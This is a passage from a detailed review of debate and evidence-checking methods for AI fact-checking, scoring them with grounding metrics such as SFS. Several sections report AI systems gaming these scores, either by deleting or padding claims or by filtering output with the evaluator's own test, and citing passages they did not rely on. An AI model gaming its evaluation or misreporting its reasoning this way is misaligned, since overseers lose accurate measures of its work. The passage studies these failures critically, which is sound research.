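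Filing evidence by name also depends on identifying the names correctly. Cao and colleagues checked 200 of the structured statements that MERMAID uses for this and found errors in 1.5% of the subjects and 7.3% of the objects. Some of these were only differences in wording, but even those could keep the system from finding a passage it already has, because the first stage of retrieval matches words.

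Cao and colleagues report that the memory reduces the number of searches. With GPT-4o, MERMAID also scored one to three points higher than FIRE, an earlier fact-checking system, on three collections of claims. The two systems differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the memory.

### True entries and wrong conclusions

Every entry in the Drug X record is correct, but a Reasoner could still wrongly conclude from entries 3 and 4 that the drug reduces the risk by one third for people over 60. Checking the entries again would not reveal the mistake, so the Checker has to compare the conclusion with the entries it cites, just as it compared the entries with their sources.

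SAURON's finalizer does part of this. For criteria that contain words such as "all" or "none", it looks for evidence about the whole set. For larger groups of criteria, a separate model call takes the cited claims as true and checks only whether together they cover every case. If the agent had sent twelve invoices, a list of ten correct ones would not be enough to support the claim that all were correct.

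Reliable entries don't settle how to interpret a criterion, which was the issue in 62 of the 65 disagreements between SAURON and the human annotators. One criterion required a report to give debt payments of $2,040. SAURON accepted a report that listed payments of $1,470 and $570 because they add up to that total, but the annotators did not, because the report never stated the total. In another case, SAURON rejected "next billing May 22" because the criterion included the year, while the annotators thought the date was clear enough. In most of the disagreements, as in this one, SAURON read the criterion more strictly than the annotators did.

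### Correct criticism that changes nothing

A system can also find an error, record it correctly and then repeat it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, studied this with 4,181 competition mathematics problems and the open model gpt-oss-120b. In one set-up, a planner divides up the problem, an executor solves it and a reviewer comments on the solution. In the other, three agents discuss a shared answer, and all three have to approve it before they submit it:

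| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that led to a different answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of repair after useful criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer's warnings were more reliable, but the executor usually kept its answer. In the shared discussion, an agent that detected an error could withhold its approval, which made its criticism much harder to ignore.

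Ignored criticism probably explains only part of the difference. If both rates in the middle of the table cover the same criticism, about 15% of changed answers were repairs with the separate reviewer, compared with 31% in the shared discussion. If the executor had changed its answer 93.5% of the time with the same success, its repair rate would have been about 14%, half that of the shared discussion. The agents in the discussion may have written more useful criticism or been better at acting on it.

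Yang and colleagues also tried to make the executor use the reviewer's comments. Requiring it to acknowledge them lowered final accuracy. Putting the comments directly in the text the executor was working from helped somewhat but did not close the gap. This suggests that, for a verified record, the Gate should change the text the Reasoner receives and not just attach scores or a warning to it, as the formal version of EGSR does.

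If the Reasoner had to follow every comment, it would sometimes abandon right answers, because reviewers sometimes reject them, as in Tanveer's olympiad experiment. Even a correct comment can distract the Reasoner if it doesn't affect the verdict.

The system needs a rule for which verified comments reach the Reasoner. It could, for example, write the next answer with and without the comment, and keep the comment only if the Checker finds the version with the comment better supported. This doubles the number of drafts, so it makes most sense for comments that could change the verdict.

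## Measuring whether reasoning rests on evidence

To choose the better supported of two drafts, a system needs to score their support. The simplest score is the fraction *k*/*N* of atomic claims that the passages entail. Shin's Supported Faithfulness Score (SFS) also considers how closely each claim resembles the passage that supports it.

### How the score works

A language model first splits the reasoning into *N* atomic claims, leaving out remarks about method or style. Software then compares each claim *c*ᵢ with every passage *e* in the evidence set and keeps the best result:

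*s*ᵢ = max over *e* in *E* of sim(*c*ᵢ, *e*) × verified(*c*ᵢ, *e*).

To calculate the similarity, a small model turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists and a value close to 1. The second factor is 1 if an entailment classifier finds that the passage entails the claim, and 0 otherwise. SFS is the average over all claims:

SFS = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*.

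Suppose a new draft about Drug X contains four claims, with these invented similarities:

| Claim | Similarity | Entailed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the drug had 40 strokes per 1,000 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.8 |
| All participants were at least 50 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.6 |
| People who did not take it had 80 strokes per 1,000 | 0.9 | No | 0 |
| The result holds for people over 60 | 0.5 | No | 0 |

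The total is 1.4, so SFS is 1.4/4 = 0.35, while *k*/*N* is 0.5. The third claim nearly copies the passage but has the wrong number (80 instead of 60), so similarity alone would be a poor test.

It is less clear what similarity adds to entailment. Shin intends it to exclude claims whose support lies outside the evidence set, but the formula compares claims only with passages in the set, so those claims would score zero even without it. In practice, similarity mostly penalises rewording. A Reasoner that copied a one-sentence passage word for word would score close to 1, while one that correctly worked out a reduction of one third would probably score lower.

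Since similarity can't exceed 1, SFS can't exceed *k*/*N*, the share of claims the classifier accepted. Direct answering, with no debate or checking, averaged 0.349 in Shin's main test, so the classifier must have accepted at least 34.9% of a response's claims on average. The true share could be much higher, for example about half if the accepted claims had an average similarity of 0.7.

### Supported claims and true claims

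Factual precision metrics also split a text into atomic claims, but they usually check those claims against a general source. The best known, from *FActScore* (2023), is the share of claims supported by a chosen source, such as Wikipedia. If that source were the system's own evidence set, FActScore would equal *k*/*N*.

The choice of source can reverse the result. "High blood pressure raises the risk of stroke" is true and Wikipedia would support it, so it would count towards FActScore. It would score zero on SFS because neither passage about Drug X mentions blood pressure. The stroke rates in the fictional trial would score above zero on SFS but would not count towards FActScore.

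Shin found that FActScore and SFS ranked debate and direct answering in opposite orders. A debate system called SocraSynth scored 0.59 on FActScore and direct answering scored 0.32, while on SFS the debate scored 0.213 and direct answering 0.349. Shin suggests that debate produces fluent text whose individual claims are true but don't rest on the evidence provided. This is plausible, because debaters may bring in a lot of background knowledge. However, Shin doesn't name the source used to calculate FActScore, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret. Shin also writes that FActScore ranks debate above EGSR, but supports this with the 0.32 for direct answering and gives no FActScore for EGSR.

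Later metrics differ mainly in which claims they count. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes two, SAFE and VeriScore. SAFE (2024) rewrites vague references and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, but critics found that it also drops many verifiable claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them.

Checking each claim separately can also miss errors in how the claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that combines facts about two men named Dick Hanley, one from American football and the other a swimmer. Every claim in it is true of one of them, so the paragraph can get a FActScore of 100%. SFS has the same weakness if the evidence set covers both men. SFS also doesn't test whether a conclusion follows from the claims before it.

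### Scoring higher by saying less

Deleting the two unsupported claims from the Drug X draft raises its SFS from 0.35 to 0.70, although the system has found no new evidence. Also deleting the second claim, which is supported, raises it to 0.80. In the most useful of the three revisions, the Gate would keep both supported claims and replace the unsupported ones with a statement that the report gives no separate figure for people over 60. That revision would score only 1.4/3 = 0.47, because no single passage entails that something is missing.

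Deleting the last claim leaves nothing to average, so Shin scores the output as zero. This is why majority-vote debate scored 0.006 after the system reduced its output to a verdict of about 30 characters. That score reflects the output format and does not measure how well the agents used the evidence before they voted.

Other metrics treat an empty answer differently. FActScore leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, and its creators warned that a model could raise its score by abstaining or stating fewer facts. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a third convention, which counts an empty answer as entirely factual. It studies conformal filtering, which deletes claims with low support scores. The method sets the threshold on separate examples so that a target share of answers should contain no false claims.

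*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports what happened on HotpotQA as the target became stricter. The last two columns follow from its figures:

| Target | Claims kept | Answers not empty | Fully supported or empty | Fully supported and not empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 67% | 81% | 81% | 62% |
| 90% | 41% | 61% | 91% | 52% |
| 95% | 11% | 21% | 98% | 19% |

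The share of questions with a non-empty, fully supported answer falls from 62% to 19%. Counting empty answers as successes hides this drop, because the success rate then rises from 81% to 98%. The strictest filter also lowers the share of remaining claims that are supported, from 90% to 87%.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measure whether the filtered text still contains enough correct information to answer the question. For the Drug X draft, this would mean checking whether a reader could still tell that the trial does not settle the claim about people over 60.

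A system can also raise its score by adding easy claims. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model only for factual precision raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Some of the facts had become less relevant to the question. With an additional reward for relevance, precision still rose by 23.1 points, and the judge preferred the new model's answers 54.4% of the time.

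Shin recommends reporting SFS together with the number of claims and the share of passages that the reasoning cites. But the main results table doesn't include claim counts, so readers can't tell whether a protocol scored well partly by saying less. In the FEVER test, the correlation between SFS and reasoning length was close to zero. This suggests that long responses have no general advantage, but a protocol could still raise its score by deleting particular claims.

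### When the Checker and the score use the same test

In EGSR's formal algorithm, the Checker assesses answers with an entailment test, and SFS scores the result with the same kind of test. If the classifier wrongly accepts a claim, the Checker and the score may share the error.

In the earlier example where only two of a draft's ten claims were supported, 60% of the claims that passed the Checker were supported. If the same classifier then measured grounding with the same passages, it would accept all of them again and give a score of 100%.

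Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, demonstrated this problem with a system that writes reports with citations. They had the system discard any sentence that failed the automatic evaluator's citation test. In one task at TREC 2025, this raised the automatic score for citation support from 0.83 to 0.99. The variants of their approach all scored between 0.97 and 0.99 in that task, while human annotators in another TREC task gave different methods scores from 0.59 to 0.80. Because the tasks differed, the gap only roughly indicates how much the automatic score was inflated. The filter may also have improved the reports, and one member of the team found the filtered citations more trustworthy, but the automatic score can't separate real improvement from inflation.

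When systems use the same judge that evaluates them, this can also change which system appears to be best. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz et al., 2025) took 60 search systems that an automatic judge had ranked much as people did, then used the same judge to reorder their results. The judge and the human assessors no longer agreed on which of the top systems was better, and the rank correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.63.

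EGSR scored slightly below direct answering on SFS, so Shin's results show no obvious sign of large inflation. The comparison with debate is still uneven, because the debate systems did not filter their claims with a similar test. Scoring every system with an unrelated classifier would help. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) recommends this kind of separation after finding highly inflated scores for systems that shared a model with the evaluator. Separation would not remove the problem completely, since different models can make the same mistakes.

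### Supported reasoning and the reasoning that produced the answer

SFS compares the finished text with the passages, so it does not measure faithfulness in the causal sense common in other research. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the written steps to the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the model gets from the prompt to the answer directly, and the written steps may only look like an explanation. SFS can't distinguish these cases. The swaps of functional groups in Chem-R's reasoning tested faithfulness in the causal sense.

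Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between whether a cited passage supports a statement and whether the model relied on that passage. A model can write an answer from memory and then look for a passage that fits. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning the model had not relied on the passage it cited.

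Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

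A few matching words redirected the citation for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% in a set based on web pages. These figures don't measure how often the model relied on the passages it cited, because a citation that stayed in place could also have been added afterwards.

Khan and Bhuyan also show why such tests need a control. In another version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage 79% to 90% of the time, but it had cited the passage every time without the planted words. The high rate came from how they had chosen the passages, though without the control it would have looked like very strong evidence of unfaithful citation.

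Causal measures also have weaknesses. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) found that measured faithfulness depends heavily on how strictly a classifier defines reliance on a hint in the prompt. It recommends reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single number.

### Does the ranking depend on the settings?

Shin tested whether SFS depends on the model that splits the reasoning into claims. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each split the same 150 texts. The average overlap between their sets of claims was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of conditions by SFS was the same with either model.

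The reported rank correlation of 1.0 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test covered only three conditions: direct answering, SocraSynth and EGSR. Three items can appear in six orders, so two random rankings would match one time in six. The two models' counts of claims per text also correlated at only 0.57. Since the claim count is the denominator of SFS, the score of an individual response could change a lot even if the averages keep their order.

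Other checks changed the similarity measure and the classifier's threshold. Three similarity measures gave rank correlations of 0.94 to 1.00. Varying the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 left the ranking unchanged and moved the scores by at most 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is small compared with the 0.136 gap between direct answering and SocraSynth, but much larger than the 0.006 gap between direct answering and EGSR.

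Shin also found that 70% of paired responses with the same verdict differed in SFS by more than 0.05, and takes this as evidence that the score captures the reasoning process. The result shows that SFS is not just another measure of accuracy, but noise could produce many of these differences. In the Drug X example, one classifier error on the first claim would change the score by 0.20.

### The human ratings

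These checks show that SFS is fairly stable, but they don't show whether it measures grounding correctly. Shin planned to test this by comparing SFS with human ratings, aiming for a correlation above 0.70. Ten people rated 30 FEVER items in a Korean-language study, and three people rated 200 SciFact items in an English-language study. Two people took part in both. The raters scored the reasoning's faithfulness from 1 to 5 and said whether it contained an unsupported claim.

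The raters hardly agreed on the five-point scale. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was at most 0.018 in either group. In the English group, two raters gave the same score 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.7% expected by chance. All three agreed on 4.5% of items, and would have agreed on 4% if they had chosen scores at random.

Scores differed by at least three points on a quarter of the English items, so the choice of Fleiss' kappa does not explain the low agreement. Kappa can understate near-agreement because it treats a 3 and a 4 as being as different as a 1 and a 5. Shin judged the ratings too unstable to use and did not calculate the planned correlation.

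In Shin's interpretation, the field's usual rating methods don't provide a stable standard, and the rankings from SFS are more reliable than the human judgments researchers would normally test them against. But a stable score can still measure the wrong thing. For example, counting the words a response copies from the passages would also give the same result every time.

Shin also gave six language models 15 items on which the theory predicts unfaithful reasoning. The human group identified none, while the models identified an average of six. Answers were scored against the theory's predictions, so anyone who called every item unfaithful would have scored 15 out of 15.

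The low agreement is more likely due to a poorly specified rating task. The same three English raters agreed much better on whether the reasoning contained an unsupported claim, with pairwise kappa between 0.15 and 0.58, compared with −0.01 to 0.03 on the five-point scale.

The two raters who took part in both studies also seem to have interpreted the task differently at first. In the Korean study, one reported an unsupported claim in every item and the other in only 5%. In the English study, the figures were 72% and 52.5%. Shin treats the changes as evidence that human judgment is unstable. Some change is to be expected because the items and the language were different, but the two raters' figures moved closer together. Shin notes that the raters had no specialised training and leaves open whether training or a more structured rubric would help.

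### Agreement in other studies

Results from other studies suggest that it would. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) reports that the original annotators of FEVER and SciFact reached kappas of 0.68 and 0.74. They judged the relation between a claim and its evidence, which is a much narrower task than rating a whole piece of reasoning.

Annotators have also agreed closely in recent studies that gave them specific instructions. In *GANDR* (2026), two annotators with legal training labelled 148 atomic claims as supported, partly supported, unsupported or wrongly cited, and they chose the same label 88.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored the grounding of a student policy assistant's answers from 0 to 2, and all three agreed on 89.7% of 39 items.

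Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, reports that two people agreed on whether the sources supported 94 of 100 cited claims. Two language models scored whole answers for groundedness from 1 to 10, but the correlation between their rankings was only 0.04, and one model gave nearly everything close to full marks. The correlation was 0.81 on the most concrete criterion, which concerned connections between papers. A vague criterion can therefore produce the same kind of disagreement between models that Shin found between people.

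Some studies report low kappas, but kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. If nearly every claim is supported, raters would agree most of the time by chance, so a few differences can bring kappa close to zero. In *SimInter* (2026), pairs of raters agreed about 89% to 93% of the time on whether claims had at least partial support, but their kappas were only 0.11 to 0.37. This doesn't explain Shin's result for English raters, who rarely gave the same score.

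Raters often disagree about whether support is full or partial. In about a third of the comparisons between two raters in *SimInter*, one chose "supported" and the other "partially supported". SFS avoids this choice by treating entailment as all or nothing, but the classifier still has to classify borderline cases.

A better test of SFS would compare the classifier's labels with those trained annotators give to the same claims and passages. Such comparisons can expose serious problems. In *GANDR*, the automatic tool matched only 45.8% of the labels on which both annotators agreed. Cochran's automatic scorer at first agreed with the two annotators on only 50 to 54 of the 100 claims. The comparison revealed that the scorer was reading only the first 1,500 characters of the evidence for one of the two systems. Fixing this raised agreement to between 65 and 69 claims.

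## What the experiments found

Shin compared EGSR with 15 other ways of judging scientific claims. Direct answering by a single model scored highest of all 16 on both accuracy and SFS. EGSR almost matched direct answering on SFS but was about 11 percentage points less accurate. It kept far more grounding than debate did.

### Sixteen ways to judge 300 claims

Every condition used GPT-4o on the same 300 claims from SciFact. Ten of the conditions were:

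| Condition | Accuracy | SFS | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 58.8% | 0.349 | 79.4% |
| Retrieval | 48.1% | 0.301 | 75.3% |
| SocraSynth debate | 48.1% | 0.213 | 74.1% |
| Debate with retrieval | 49.4% | 0.204 | 74.5% |
| DebateCV | 51.7% | 0.200 | 82.7% |
| Majority-vote debate | 53.6% | 0.006 | 85.9% |
| UDPO, a one-sided debate | 16.5% | 0.207 | 73.4% |
| Questioning without external evidence | 35.3% | 0.308 | 65.6% |
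| Socratic Self-Refine (SSR) | 21.1% | 0.333 | 67.3% |
| EGSR | 48.2% | 0.343 | 53.6% |

In SSR, a single model revises the step it is least confident about. Three of the six conditions not in the table are EGSR variants, with accuracies of 48% to 50% and SFS between 0.324 and 0.338.

EGSR's SFS was 98% of direct answering's, compared with 61% for SocraSynth and 57% for DebateCV. But EGSR got about 32 fewer of the 300 claims right than direct answering did, a larger gap than chance would explain. It was also 3.5 points less accurate than DebateCV. Shin accepts that EGSR is the wrong choice when accuracy is the goal.

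The confidence column is more favourable to EGSR. Its average confidence was 5 points above its accuracy, compared with 21 points for direct answering and 32 for majority-vote debate. A reader would therefore be less likely to trust EGSR's answers too much, although close averages don't guarantee that it was more confident when it was right.

### What direct answering saw

How to interpret the comparison with direct answering depends on whether that method was given the evidence. Shin leaves the prompts to supplementary files, but direct answering almost certainly had the passages in its prompt, because it cited 62% of the supplied evidence. EGSR cited 61% and SocraSynth 50%.

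This could also explain why retrieval did worse than direct answering on both measures. If direct answering already had the passages that SciFact pairs with each claim, a search could easily replace them with less useful ones. EGSR also searches for passages, and its accuracy was almost the same as plain retrieval's (48.2% and 48.1%). So its accuracy may be lower than direct answering's because of the passages it found, not its questions or checks.

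If so, retrieval is the fairer comparison, and EGSR improved on it, raising SFS from 0.301 to 0.343 with no loss of accuracy. Finding out would require running EGSR on exactly the passages that direct answering received.

### Does external evidence explain the result?

To test whether the evidence was responsible for EGSR's grounding, Shin compared EGSR with a version that asks Socratic questions but answers them without going back to a source. SFS was 0.343 with external evidence and 0.308 without it. Shin concludes that returning to the evidence is what matters.

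The other conditions make this hard to accept. SocraSynth scored 0.213, so questioning without external evidence closes almost three quarters of the gap between SocraSynth and EGSR. SSR, which also uses no external source, closes over 90%. Adding retrieval to debate did not help, since SFS fell from 0.213 to 0.204.

Grounding was also low without debate. A single model following a Socratic chain of thought scored 0.221, about the same as SocraSynth. Perhaps longer or more exploratory reasoning introduces more claims that go beyond the passages, with or without other agents.

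The version without external evidence is also a weak control. It was right only 35.3% of the time, and random guessing among three verdicts would be right about 33% of the time, so something other than the missing evidence may have lowered its accuracy.

The effect size for this comparison also looks too large. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Shin reports *d* = 1.06 for the SFS gap of 0.130 between EGSR and SocraSynth, but *d* = 0.71 for the gap of 0.035 between EGSR and the version without evidence. If the scores varied about as much in both comparisons, the second value should be closer to 0.3.

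### Replications and inconsistencies

Shin repeated the experiment with 1,000 FEVER claims, but in this version of EGSR the same model wrote the reasoning and generated the evidence. Shin acknowledges that this tests self-questioning rather than checking against an outside source.

FEVER can still test whether debate reduces grounding, and debate did reduce it, but only very slightly. The difference in SFS between SocraSynth and direct answering was *d* = −0.09, compared with −1.12 on SciFact. With so many claims, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. About 15% of the 16,000 planned FEVER evaluations failed, which could affect the comparison if some conditions failed more often than others.

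The replication with Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered only a few conditions. Majority-vote debate had an SFS of 0.011 and EGSR had 0.331, close to the GPT-4o results. Shin gives these as 3.2% and 95% of the baseline, and dividing by GPT-4o's direct-answering score of 0.349 gives the same percentages. Without Claude's score for direct answering, we can't tell how much grounding EGSR kept compared with a single Claude answer.

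GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both date from 2024. Current models are far more capable, so the differences between these methods may have changed.

With GPT-4o, most of the gap between SocraSynth's SFS and that of direct answering was there in the first round, which does not fit the explanation that grounding mainly disappears as agents exchange arguments. SocraSynth scored 0.156 in that round, compared with 0.349 for direct answering. Its score fell to 0.125 by the fourth round and recovered slightly to 0.131 in the fifth. SocraSynth's overall score of 0.213 is higher than any of these round scores, so Shin must have scored something other than a simple average of the rounds.

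Some of the paper's statements also conflict with its results table:

- **UDPO:** The text and figure captions describe a collapse in grounding, with SFS near zero, but the table gives 0.207, in line with the other debates.
- **Majority-vote debate:** The reported 95% interval for its drop in SFS is 0.193 to 0.222, but the drop from direct answering is 0.343. The interval would fit the gap of 0.207 between majority-vote debate and SocraSynth. That number is also UDPO's score in the table, so a copying error is possible.
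- **Significance:** Shin marks the hypothesis about adversarial evidence as confirmed at *p* = 0.018, although the stated threshold is 0.010.

The significance problem may be less serious than it looks. Shin used the Holm–Bonferroni method, which tests the smallest *p*-value against the strictest threshold and relaxes the threshold for each larger one. With eight hypotheses, the threshold for the second-largest *p*-value is 0.025, so 0.018 would pass. This assumes that a hypothesis about costs, for which Shin gives no *p*-value, had already passed.

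### Requiring agents to name their facts

Another approach keeps the debate but makes the agents justify their claims. Wang and Yang (2026) tested this with medical exam questions in *The Consistency Illusion*. In their Grounded Debate Protocol, each step must contain a claim and a "ground" (a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline). During the debate, agents must also agree with, disagree with or extend specific claims by the others, and an agent that disagrees must name its own ground. No role looks up the grounds, so an agent can still cite a guideline that doesn't exist.

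Wang and Yang wanted to know whether agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. In one of their examples, three agents correctly choose atropine for a slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. A majority vote would count this as full agreement.

Their alignment metric, CARA, compares the reasoning steps of agents who chose the majority answer. For steps *r* and *r*′ from two agents, it uses

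align(*r*, *r*′) = −1 if the estimated probability of a contradiction is above 0.7, and cos(*r*, *r*′) otherwise.

The cosine measures how similar two steps are in meaning. For each step, the software keeps the highest cosine with any of the other agent's steps. It then averages these values in both directions and across all pairs of agents, and rescales the average to run from 0 to 1. For example, if one agent's three steps have best matches of 0.9, 0.8 and −1, the average is 0.23, or 0.62 after rescaling.

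By this definition, a step counts as contradictory only if it contradicts every step in the other agent's reasoning, because otherwise the software would keep a better match. A direct contradiction between two steps can therefore go uncounted.

With three agents running Qwen 2.5 72B, ordinary debate reduced both contradictions and similarity:

| Debate and question set | Contradictions before | Contradictions after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
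|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MedQA | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| Ordinary, MedThink-Bench | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Grounded, MedQA | 11.7% | 9.8% | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| Grounded, MedThink-Bench | 13.7% | 12.7% | 0.836 | 0.914 |

Wang and Yang call the pattern in ordinary debate a consistency illusion, because the agents drop conflicting statements without coming to share reasons. However, the fall in contradictions is uncertain because the metric excludes the roughly 15% of questions where no two agents agreed on an answer after ordinary debate. If all of these counted as fully contradictory, the contradiction rate for debate would be higher than for independent voting.

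The Grounded Debate Protocol greatly increased alignment compared with ordinary debate, with effect sizes of *d* = 1.43 on MedQA, 1.62 on MedThink-Bench, and 1.99 in a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B.

Part of this gain may follow directly from the instructions, because agents that must respond to each other's claims tend to repeat them, which makes their reasoning more similar. When Wang and Yang removed the labels "claim", "ground" and "stance" from the text, the effect shrank by only 6% to 10%, but the repeated claims remained. When GPT-4o judged overall logic, it still scored the grounded debates higher, at 4.86 out of 5 compared with 4.50. Three medically trained raters agreed closely with one another on the alignment of 50 pairs of responses, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with CARA.

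It is also unclear whether more similar reasoning is better. Wang and Yang treat different but compatible routes to the same answer as a severe failure, but two independent arguments for a diagnosis may be stronger evidence than two versions of one argument, as with the independent readings in the one-bit example.

The comparison with experts is more informative because it uses an outside reference. With independent voting, 88.8% of the steps medical experts had listed appeared in at least one agent's reasoning. This fell to 80.2% after ordinary debate and 85.6% after grounded debate. The grounded agents had covered 88.2% before they debated, so grounded debate also lost some expert reasoning, but much less than ordinary debate did.

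The protocol did not improve accuracy:

| Test | Independent vote | Ordinary debate | Grounded debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Qwen | 83.8% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
| MedThink-Bench, Qwen | 41.5% | 41.5% | 39.1% |
| MedThink-Bench, Llama | 49.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but grounded debate was the least accurate method in all three tests. Ordinary debate's 84.2% accuracy on MedQA is hard to interpret because 15% of the questions ended without a majority answer. If those counted as errors, over 99% of the other answers would have to be right. Wang and Yang presumably scored those questions some other way, such as by breaking ties or leaving them out.

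### Better results for debate

DebateCV did much better in its developers' own tests than in Shin's. He and colleagues used 500 AVeriTeC claims and tested each method with the evidence that human fact-checkers had used, with automatically retrieved evidence and with no evidence. These are the accuracies without any special training. GPT-4o gave the final verdict in DebateCV, and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini argued both sides:

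| Method | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o model | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Vote among three | 71.2% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Two cooperating agents | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| DebateCV | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

With the fact-checkers' evidence, DebateCV was 11.6 points more accurate than one model and 4.6 points more accurate than a vote. Without evidence, the vote was more accurate than DebateCV. This makes sense if debate helps mainly by drawing attention to evidence that a model would overlook or misinterpret in a single reading.

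One claim was that New Zealand's abortion law does not require medical care for babies born alive after an abortion. The single model accepted it because parliament had rejected an amendment that would have added this duty. In the debate, the agent opposing the claim pointed out that the law already contained the duty and that parliament had rejected the amendment as redundant. The moderator then correctly refuted the claim.

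However, two cooperating agents did almost as well as the debaters. They scored 0.6 points lower (about three claims) with the fact-checkers' evidence and 0.4 points lower (about two claims) with retrieved evidence. Discussing the evidence may therefore matter more than taking opposite sides.

The advantage over a single model remained after training, although it was smaller. With the fact-checkers' evidence, a trained Llama 3.1 8B moderator was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a Llama model trained to judge claims on its own. With retrieved evidence, the figures were 72.0% and 70.2%.

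Before training, debate also made the Llama moderator report conflicting evidence too often instead of deciding for or against a claim. With retrieved evidence, it gave this verdict to 26.2% of the claims that should have received a different one, compared with 12.6% for a single model. Two agents with fixed positions will usually make a dispute look balanced, even when one side has much better evidence.

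DebateCV beat a single model here but lost to one in Shin's study, possibly because the claims and evidence were different. The system may also have differed, since Shin calls the tested version a "conformity-vote variant", whereas the original has a moderator and no vote. The study by He and colleagues did not measure grounding, so its results don't contradict the low SFS. They do show that debate over good evidence can be considerably more accurate than a single answer.

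### When debate beats a vote

A vote can pick the wrong answer even when one of the agents has the right one. Zhao and colleagues call the share of such questions "recoverable headroom" and use it to explain when debate helps. Their formula for the gain over a vote on the initial answers is, in words,

gain = right answers recovered + new right answers − right answers lost.

In one test on academic subjects, a vote among four agents was right 72.3% of the time. In another 11.7% of cases, at least one agent gave the right answer before the debate, but that answer lost the vote. Debate recovered these right answers in 5.3% of all cases and produced right answers that no agent had given at first in another 0.7%, but it lost right answers that the vote had chosen in 2.0%. The net gain was 4.0 percentage points.

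Most of the improvement came from choosing better among existing answers, which is consistent with the information-theoretic argument.

Zhao and colleagues compared 20 independent answers with a debate that took similar computing effort. In the debate, four agents each answered and then debated for three rounds, producing 16 responses in total. Debate raised average accuracy from 71.6% to 74.8% with Qwen3-4B and from 58.2% to 60.1% with OLMo-3-7B.

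These gains were uneven. Most of Qwen's 3.2-point improvement came from 60 questions about morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, the average gain was 0.8 points. Debate averaged 67.7% on the same 60 questions in five later runs, so the result also varied a lot with the settings. The later runs did not repeat the vote. With OLMo, debate lowered accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 88.3% to 85.3%.

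Zhao and colleagues tested whether the agents' interaction mattered by applying the same final step, a vote with a judge to break ties, at different points in the debate. Accuracy averaged 76.5% before any debate and 78.5% after three rounds, across four groups of Qwen agents and five sets of questions. The final step alone therefore can't explain the improvement, although the later result also came from four times as many agent responses.

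Debate also removed some right answers. Before the debate, at least one agent was right on 84.0% of questions. After five rounds, this fell to 79.3%, while the share of groups in which all agents agreed rose from 66% to 96%. A system that keeps the early answers could let a Checker examine them.

The models responded to the content of an argument as well as to the number of agents behind an answer. When Zhao and colleagues compared correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed, the correct ones moved both models further towards the right answer. In another test, three short messages supporting the right answer raised average accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5%. The researchers knew which answer to support, so this test shows how much reliable feedback could help but doesn't measure how often other agents would provide it.

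### Costs and missing comparisons

Shin's cost figures are probably mislabelled. The table gives $1.12 per claim for direct answering, $12.04 for DebateCV and $32.85 for SocraSynth. If these are totals for all 300 claims, the costs per claim are $0.004, $0.04 and $0.11. These would be much closer to the costs He and colleagues report, which are $0.006 for a single GPT-4o answer and $0.021 for DebateCV.

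The correction would reverse the cost comparison between EGSR and direct answering. Shin did not record what EGSR cost but estimates $0.05 to $2 per claim. At $0.05, EGSR looks far cheaper than direct answering at $1.12. If direct answering really cost $0.004, EGSR would be at least 13 times as expensive.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because debaters also read each other's responses. In He and colleagues' tests, DebateCV used about seven times as many tokens as a single answer and 35% more than a vote among three agents. It still cost less than the vote ($0.021 compared with $0.028) because its debaters ran on a cheaper model. The Grounded Debate Protocol makes the same number of calls as ordinary debate and uses about 9% more tokens, but the independent vote Wang and Yang compared it with makes half as many calls.

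These experiments separate some of the possible causes better than others:

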